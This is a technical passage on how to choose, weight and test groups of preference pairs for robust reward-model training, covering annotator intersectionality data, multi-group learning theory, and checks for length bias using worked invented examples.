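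A developer cannot protect every possible subgroup, because the people a classifier misclassifies are also a subgroup, and any imperfect classifier treats them badly. The developer therefore has to decide which combinations of attributes are worth protecting before looking at the errors.

### Which combinations matter to annotators?

The best evidence on demographic combinations comes from safety ratings. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 judgements of the DICES chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. They used a multilevel model, which in simplified form describes the tendency of rater $i$ to call conversation $j$ unsafe as

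$$a + u_i + v_j + b_{\text{race}} + b_{\text{gender}} + c_{\text{race, gender}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the rater's own strictness, $v_j$ is how unsafe people in general find the conversation, and $c$ is the extra effect of a particular combination. Each person judged about 400 conversations, so without $u_i$ the model could count one strict rater as about 400 separate pieces of evidence about a group. The full model also crosses race with age, education and the phase of data collection.

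Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. Women reported fewer safety problems than men among East Asian raters, but more among White and South Asian raters. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

The crossed terms added little to the model's overall fit. Demographics and the phase of data collection explained 28.1% of the variation without them and 29.7% with them. Including the individual raters and conversations brought the figure to 60.4% in both cases. Knowing a person's cell therefore helps little in predicting their ratings, even though some cells may differ a great deal. The estimates for small groups also rest on few people, such as the 24 East Asian raters.

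*GRASP* instead divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A result of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. *GRASP* uses 104 of the same raters as the multilevel model, so it is not an independent check on that model. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the same index for their image ratings.

| Ratings | Broad group | Index | Combination | Index |
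|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | White raters | 0.91 | White men | 1.26 |
| Conversations | White raters | 0.91 | White women | 0.75 |
| Conversations | Asian raters | 0.87 | Asian women | 0.54 |
| Images | Ages 18–27 | 1.04 | Black raters aged 18–27 | 1.39 |
| Images | Women | 1.04 | Women aged 44 and over | 1.02 |

White raters look unremarkable as a group because the men agreed with one another unusually often and the women unusually rarely. The men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But there were only nine White men and nine Asian women, and some combinations of race and age had just two people, too few for *GRASP* to test. Of the combinations in the table, only White men and younger Black raters still had a statistically significant index after correcting for the number of tests.

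An index well below 1 is a reason to be cautious about giving a cell its own weight. Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with one another, so extra weight on their pairs would not move a reward model towards a preference they share.

The image ratings suggest that gender and age, the pair in the opening example, are unlikely to need groups of their own. No combination of the two had a significant index, whereas several combinations involving ethnicity did. With a limited budget, it therefore makes more sense to cross ethnicity with gender or age than to cross gender with age. However, Rastogi and colleagues mostly picked images that had divided earlier raters, which probably makes differences between people look larger than they would in ordinary data. The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns safety ratings and does not show that a reward model has a high loss on the combinations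 that stand out.

### Groups that overlap

Grouping by every combination of two attributes produces fewer groups than full crossing. The five attributes above have 138 such combinations. Age band by region divides the data most finely, and its groups still average 1,667 pairs. These two-way groups would reveal the problem in the opening example, but they can also miss a failure. For example, with three two-valued attributes and eight equal cells, each two-way group can contain one cell with a loss of 0.3 and one with a loss of 0.9, so every group averages 0.6.

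Two-way groups are not a partition, because each pair belongs to ten of them. Minimax training can still use them. The weight on pair $i$ is the sum of its shares from all the groups that contain it:

$$w_i = \sum_{g \ni i} \frac{\alpha_g}{N_g}.$$

Adding broad groups to a full set of cells would change nothing, since no broad group can have a higher loss than its worst cell. Overlapping groups are useful when some cells are too small to include.

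Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a different target for overlapping groups. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of candidate predictors and $L(f \mid g)$ the mean loss of predictor $f$ on group $g$. Multi-group learning looks for a single $f$ with

$$L(f \mid g) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

The benchmark for each group is the candidate that does best on that group alone. Minimax training has no such benchmark, so in the earlier example of code and chat, it could stop when the model had learned almost nothing about code, because chat had the higher loss floor.

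Minimax training on excess loss comes closer to this target. It makes the largest excess as small as the chosen type of model allows, but that may still be large. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) points out that $\mathcal{H}$ may contain no candidate that does well on every group. A multi-group learner can combine several candidates. If the groups do not overlap, it can use each group's best one. If they do overlap, it could fit a separate predictor for every pattern of membership, which *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes as the simpler approach, but this brings back the small cells of full crossing.

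Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, build a list of rules instead:

1. Start with the candidate that has the lowest average loss over all the data.
2. Look for a group on which some other candidate beats the current predictor by more than a set margin.
3. Add a rule at the top of the list that uses this candidate for every member of the group.
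4. Repeat until no group has a better candidate.

A new rule can undo an earlier one for people who belong to both groups, so the search may return to the same group. The search must still end, because an improvement of at least 0.05 on a group with at least 5% of the data lowers the average loss by at least 0.0025. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most 400 such improvements.

The list is simple, but its error guarantee is weaker than it could be. Tosh and Hsu also give a more complicated method with an error of order

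$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{G}|)}{N_g}},$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates and $|\mathcal{G}|$ the number of groups. Halving this error takes four times as many examples from a group. By their account, the original method of Rothblum and Yona needed about 256 times as many. The number of groups matters little because it appears only in the logarithm, but each group's size matters a lot. A large neural network has so many possible settings that the formula gives no useful number for a reward model, though it shows why a long list of groups need not be a problem in itself.

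Multi-group learning requires the input to determine an example's groups. Groups based on prompt domain meet this condition, as do groups based on annotator demographics if the reward model receives them. Groups based on whether the winning answer is longer or shorter do not, because the input doesn't include which answer won. Always picking the shorter answer is best in one of these groups and always picking the longer is best in the other, so no single model can match the best performance in both.

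Groups based on length sign therefore still need minimax or fixed weights. The developer can cross length sign with the attribute that the bias varies most across, much as Alloula and colleagues' best partition crossed label, bias and bystander. Crossing length sign with the four domains makes eight groups, averaging 6,250 pairs each.

Rothblum and Yona warn that the strength of the guarantee depends on which groups and candidates the developer chooses. A developer could leave a group off the list, or choose candidates that all serve it badly, and still meet the target.

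### An algorithm for overlapping preferences

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) apply the multi-group idea to human comparisons. They consider one prompt with a few fixed answers and users who belong to one or more known groups. Their algorithm learns a policy that gives each user a lottery, meaning a probability of receiving each answer. Each group's benchmark is the single lottery that would give its members the highest average satisfaction.

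The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for every group, and learns from one comparison per user:

1. **Mix the lotteries.** A new user's lottery is a weighted average of the lotteries for all the groups the user belongs to.
2. **Ask for a comparison.** The algorithm draws one answer from this lottery and another at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one.
3. **Score the two answers.** The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one. An unexpected win counts for more.
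4. **Update the user's groups.** Each of their lotteries moves towards the winner. A group's weight rises if its lottery would have done better than the mixture.

Suppose a user is a woman and a coffee expert. The women's lottery gives coffee A a probability of 30%, the experts' gives it 50%, and both give coffee B 10%. An equally weighted mixture of the two gives A 40% and B 10%. If she prefers B, it scores $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ and A scores $-0.1/0.5 = -0.2$. The women's lottery then scores $0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.02$, and the experts' scores $-0.02$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the women's weight rises by 1% and the experts' falls by 1%. If she had preferred A, as the mixture predicted, A would have scored only 0.2.

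After all the comparisons, the final policy averages the policies from every round. The theory limits how strongly a group's members could prefer any fixed lottery to this policy, measured as the share of comparisons the lottery would win minus the share it would lose. With high probability, this margin is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\big(1+\tau+\ln(K/\delta)+\ln\ln(eT)\big)}{T\,p_k}},$$

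where $m$ is the number of answers, $K$ the number of groups, $T$ the number of users and $p_k$ the share of users in group $k$. The lotteries must stay within a KL divergence of $\tau$ from a reference lottery, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With the settings of the coffee experiment below, going from 6 groups to 480 raises the main term of the full bound by about 39%. Shrinking a group from 25% of users to 1% multiplies it by five.

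Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learner saw one comparison per person, simulated from that person's ratings. One of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Learning a separate lottery for each combination of these five attributes could have split about 3,000 training users 32 ways. In a second experiment, a language model played different people and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

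A group's distortion is its members' average satisfaction under the group's best lottery, divided by the average satisfaction they actually got. The table gives the worst group's distortion, averaged over many runs. Lower is better, and 1 means the members were as satisfied on average as they would be under their group's best lottery.

| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
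| Same algorithm, no groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning looks for one lottery that no other lottery beats across the whole population. In the coffee example, it served the worst group less well than handing out the four coffees at random, and the group method was only slightly better than random. One reason may be that $\tau = 0.5$ kept every lottery, including the benchmarks, fairly close to random. No coffee could have a probability above about 73%.

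The theory does not explain these results. For a group with a quarter of the users, the full bound at 95% confidence is about 1.8, but the margin can never exceed 1. The main experiments also assumed that people always choose the option they rated higher, and the theory gives no guarantee about satisfaction in that case. With noisier choices, the group method still did better than Nash learning on the coffees (1.09 against 1.27).

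Applying the method to a reward model would require more than scaling it up. The method learns probabilities for a short list of answers to one prompt, whereas a reward model has to score new answers to new prompts. The method also needs to know which groups each user belongs to when it gives an answer, and many assistants will not have that information.

The method also does not find hidden cells by itself. In the example where younger women and older men prefer answer 1 and everyone else prefers answer 2, suppose the developer lists only women, men, younger users and older users. Each of these groups splits evenly, so choosing an answer by coin flip meets all four benchmarks. Adding the four cells to the list solves this. Going from four groups to eight barely changes the bound, but each cell has half as many users as a one-attribute group, which makes the main term of its bound about 41%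 larger.

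## How can a partition be tested before training on it?

A developer can reject many partitions just by counting pairs. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 preference pairs about chat and code.

| | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Total | Share won by the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5,600 | 1,400 | 7,000 | 80% |
| Code | 1,650 | 1,350 | 3,000 | 55% |
| Both | 7,250 | 2,750 | 10,000 | 72.5% |

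Annotator group A supplied 8,000 of the pairs and group B supplied 2,000. Both groups judged chat and code in the same proportions and with the same results, so the longer answer won 72.5% of each group's pairs.

The developer starts with the checks that take the least effort. These are naming the failure, using the metadata to check whether any group weights could remove it, estimating the loss floors, and counting the examples in the smallest group. The developer then compares the partition with simpler alternatives in short training runs, and audits the results on groups that were not used in training.

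### Name the failure

"The model is less accurate on code" only describes a gap, and a gap between groups is not enough reason to train on them, as Alloula and colleagues found. Suppose an average-loss model ranks 85% of pairs correctly when the longer answer won and 50% when the shorter one won, in both domains. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{chat: } 0.80 \times 85\% + 0.20 \times 50\% = 78\%, \qquad \text{code: } 0.55 \times 85\% + 0.45 \times 50\% \approx 69\%.$$

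The model is less accurate on code only because shorter answers win more often there. The gap disappears if the developer compares the domains separately for pairs where the longer answer wins and pairs where the shorter one wins. Accuracy is 75% in both annotator groups, although in each group the model gets half of the pairs with a shorter winner wrong. The failure the developer should record is that the model favours longer answers too strongly.

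Each partition suits a different failure.

| | Annotator groups | Domain groups | Length-sign groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure addressed | Poor predictions for a group with few labels | Poor predictions in a rare or crowded-out domain | Reward for length itself |
| Failure missed | A length bias that all groups share | A length bias within each domain; conflict between annotators | Too little data from one domain or annotator group |
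| Source of labels | Annotators' records | Dataset names or a classifier | Answer lengths and preference labels |
| Main risk | Near-ties when groups want opposite answers | Extra weight on the domain with the highest loss floor | Over-correction and extra weight on mislabelled pairs |

The developer also needs a target. In this example, chat should still make up 70% of the data, and the longer answer should win 50% of the pairs in each domain because length should not predict the winner. For real data, reviewers would have to judge a sample again to find how often the longer answer should win. A random sample of 400 pairs estimates that share to within about 5 percentage points.

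### Check whether any weights can remove it

Weighting the annotator groups cannot change the overall share, because the share is 72.5% in both groups. With domain groups, giving chat a weight of $\alpha$ makes the overall share $0.55 + 0.25\alpha$. This falls to 55% only when $\alpha = 0$, that is, when training uses no chat pairs.

Weighting the two length-sign groups equally brings the share of pairs that the longer answer wins to 50% overall. But the longer answer still wins 60% of the reweighted chat pairs and 32% of the code pairs, so a reward model could learn to reward length in chat and penalise it in code. Splitting the pairs by both domain and length sign gives four groups, and weighting these can bring the share to 50% within each domain.

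The divergence that Alloula and colleagues used to compare partitions summarises this in one number. Let $Q$ be the target distribution, $Q(g)$ the share of group $g$ in it, and $Q_g$ and $P_g$ the target and training distributions inside that group. The lowest divergence that any weights can reach is

$$\min_{\alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(Q \,\Big\|\, \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g P_g\Big) = \sum_{g=1}^{K} Q(g)\, \mathrm{KL}(Q_g \,\|\, P_g).$$

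The best weight for each group is its share of the target, $\alpha_g = Q(g)$, so the developer can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. The table gives the results at these weights.

| Groups | Longer answer wins, chat | Longer answer wins, code | Lowest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 80% | 55% | 0.158 |
| Domains | 80% | 55% | 0.158 |
| Length sign | 60% | 32% | 0.045 |
| Domain and length sign | 50% | 50% | 0 |

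Domain groups do no better than annotator groups here. Moving weight from chat to code lowers the overall share but doesn't change the share within either domain.

The developer should repeat the calculation with the weights that training will actually use. Equal weights on the four crossed groups would raise code from 30% to 50% of the data, with a divergence of 0.082. Weights of 35% for each chat group and 15% for each code group would keep code at 30%. The choice of weights can also matter when group labels contain errors. When half of the $(A,Y)$ labels were wrong, Alloula and colleagues calculated a divergence of 0.118 for the best weights and 0.189 for equal sampling.

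This check covers only the attributes in the metadata, so a divergence of zero for length and domain does not rule out a bias towards confident answers.

### Estimate loss floors and count the smallest group

Group DRO can put its weight on a group whose loss is already as low as any model could get it, so the developer needs an estimate of that floor for each group. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, suggests a way to estimate it. It trains a reward model on everyone's data, continues training it on each minority group, and treats each resulting specialist's performance as the best attainable for its group. A specialist's loss on held-out pairs then gives a rough upper estimate of the floor. Starting from the shared model helps when a group has too few pairs to train a good specialist from scratch.

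This works for domains and annotator groups. Length-sign groups need repeated labels instead, because a specialist could learn just which length wins. Suppose several reviewers judge 100 of the 1,400 chat pairs in which the shorter answer won. If most reviewers prefer the longer answer in 30 of those pairs, about 420 labels in the group are probably wrong, and the developer should correct them before giving the group more weight.

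The smallest of the four crossed groups has 1,350 pairs. If the developer uses 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test, the test has 270 pairs. Accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the test can detect a large improvement but not a small one. Splitting the groups again by annotator would leave group B with 54 test pairs in the smallest cell and a standard error of nearly 7 points.

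The pairs used for choosing settings matter as much as those used for training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven training methods on four image and text classification tasks. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings became unreliable when the validation data had too few minority examples.

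Alloula and colleagues ran a more direct test with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the examples an initial model got wrong. Because it uses no group labels in training, they could vary the groups used to choose its settings while keeping everything else the same. The table shows its AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

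| Groups used to choose settings | Chest X-rays | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.786 |
| $(A,Y)$ | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| $S$ | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| $(Y,S,A)$ | 0.682 | 0.831 |
| Average-loss training, for comparison | 0.740 | 0.805 |

The $(Y,S,A)$ partition was the best one for reweighting, but it led to poor settings for the X-rays. Small validation groups are a likely reason, since the rarest of the eight cells makes up 1.25% of the biased data and the whole X-ray dataset has only 3,225 images. It is less clear why choosing settings by sex worked as well as choosing them by $(A,Y)$ on the X-rays, even though reweighting by sex did not help.

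### Run cheap controls

Higher worst-group accuracy after group DRO could come from the partition, the adversarial weights or some other change in training. Three controls help separate these explanations.

Average-loss training needs the same random seeds, number of settings tried and stopping rule as group DRO, because a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the benefit of grouping. On the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for average-loss training. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% with the same method after choosing its settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy.

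**Equal sampling** draws equally from every group and ignores the losses. Idrissi and colleagues tested two versions. One samples small groups more often, and the other discards examples until all groups match the smallest in size. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
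| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO clearly beat equal sampling on the sentence pairs, but both averaged 81.3% on the other three tasks. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the sentence task differs because its misleading words help the classifier on only a small proportion of the data. If equal sampling matches group DRO on preference pairs, the developer can keep the partition and drop the adversarial weights.

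Later comparisons show that how the data is equalised matters. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) balanced the classes in the hair-colour and comment tasks. Sampling rare examples more often, or giving them more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training runs, probably because the model overfitted the smallest group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports a similar decline after balancing the groups themselves. Discarding pairs avoids repeating examples but loses data. In the example, it would leave 5,400 of the 10,000 pairs, or 4,000 if chat must stay at 70% of the data.

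Ramesh and colleagues did not include an equal-sampling control in their five-country experiment. They acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

**A random partition** shows whether a gain depends on what the groups mean. The developer shuffles the group labels, keeping the group sizes the same, and trains again. In the example, the longer answer would win close to 72.5% of the pairs in every shuffled group, so the weights could barely affect the length bias. If training on the shuffled groups helps as much as training on the real ones, the gain has another cause, such as stronger regularisation. Alloula and colleagues found that training on random groups generally did worse than average-loss training, most likely because the correction methods are themselves less effective on the same data. One shuffle can give a good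 result by chance, so the developer should repeat the test with several.

Using small models reduces the compute these runs need. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* mostly used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, with the same random seeds for weighted and unweighted runs. Training with learned weights for individual pairs lowered the loss on held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs by 15%, and weights learned with small models could also help much larger ones. Group weights may transfer less reliably, because a larger model can memorise a small group more easily.

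### Audit groups that training did not use

Training on one partition can hide problems in groups that the partition doesn't separate. If the developer trains on domain and length sign, the audit should include the annotator groups and other properties of the answers, such as how confident they sound. The developer should choose these audit groups in advance and not use them to choose settings, because otherwise they become part of training.

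A single fairness measure can miss the failure. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to reward-model training so that the chance of ranking a pair correctly does not depend on demographic group. In the example, the average-loss model already meets this requirement because it ranks 75% of pairs correctly for both annotator groups, yet it still favours longer answers too strongly.

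*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), an outside audit, used survey data and PRISM to compare existing reward models with the opinions of different social groups. The models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others', but the choice of reward model made more difference than demographics. Agreement with PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. A developer should therefore use the same starting model for every partition, or differences between models could hide the effect of the groups.

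### Test the answers that the reward model selects

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on held-out pairs may be misleading when the assistant's own answers differ substantially from the answers in those pairs.

Selection also makes small biases more visible. Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 point and 100 words. A reward model that scores an answer as its quality plus 0.002 points per word ranks about 94% of pairs correctly by quality. But when it selects the best of 16 answers, the selected answer is on average 35 words longer than a typical one. Selecting by quality alone would not increase the average length.

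*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a strong signal of how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. High accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning, because those also depended on the training setup.

Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can pass the usual test and still leave reward models biased. When they applied a published length correction to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on a general set of prompts. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The correction also lowered one model's accuracy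 by 3.6 points when it picked from several answers to school mathematics problems.

A developer can test the example dataset's partition by having two assistants from different model families each write 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts. The average-loss reward model and the group-weighted one each pick the highest-scoring answer from every set of 16. The developer then compares the chosen answers' correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two assistants because the same reward model can succeed with one and fail with another.

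Agreement with the user is worth measuring even when the partition is based only on length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A reward model that scores shorter answers higher could therefore also reward agreement, although their experiment with a length penalty found no significant change in sycophancy.

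The developer should also compare the spread of the scores before and after reweighting. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it affects reinforcement learning as much as halving the penalty $\beta$.

### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment appears to train the same reward model on the same pairs with all three partitions. In the closest studies, Ramesh and colleagues grouped only by country, Su and colleagues only by domain, and Zhang and colleagues only by length sign. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) found that group DRO and Just Train Twice both did better than a standard reinforcement learning method. However, it compared them for training the assistant rather than the reward model, and it did not compare ways of grouping preference pairs.

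A direct test would need a dataset that records the annotator's group, the domain and both answers. Researchers could make five versions of it:

1. **Original data:** This version shows what happens without an artificial failure.
2. **A planted bias:** A stock phrase opens 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones.
3. **A rare domain:** The researchers remove most of the pairs from one domain.
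4. **A rare annotator group:** They remove most of the pairs from one group.
5. **Conflicting annotators:** They reverse one group's labels on some prompts.

The planted bias follows *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which used the same percentages. If the phrase is added independently to each answer, it appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%. The other 32% of pairs, which have it in both answers or neither, would need a separate group with a fixed weight. The test data would have the phrase in 30% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it would no longer predict which answer was chosen.

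Each version would need one model trained on average loss and ten trained on groups, one for each combination of five partitions (annotator, domain, bias sign, domain crossed with bias sign, and random) and two methods (equal sampling and group DRO). With five random seeds, that makes 275 models across all versions. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 classifiers in about 40 hours of computing on a data-centre GPU, but even small reward models would probably take longer.

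If the planted phrase is equally common in every domain and annotator group, only the two partitions that include the bias sign should remove the planted bias. Domain groups should help most with the rare domain. Annotator groups should help with the rare annotator group, but not with conflicting labels unless the model also receives the annotator's group. If domain groups alone greatly reduce the planted bias, something besides the group weights is responsible.

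Planted failures have a known correct answer, but they are simpler than real ones. Fresh reviewers would therefore need to judge a test set for the original data, including answers selected by each trained reward model.
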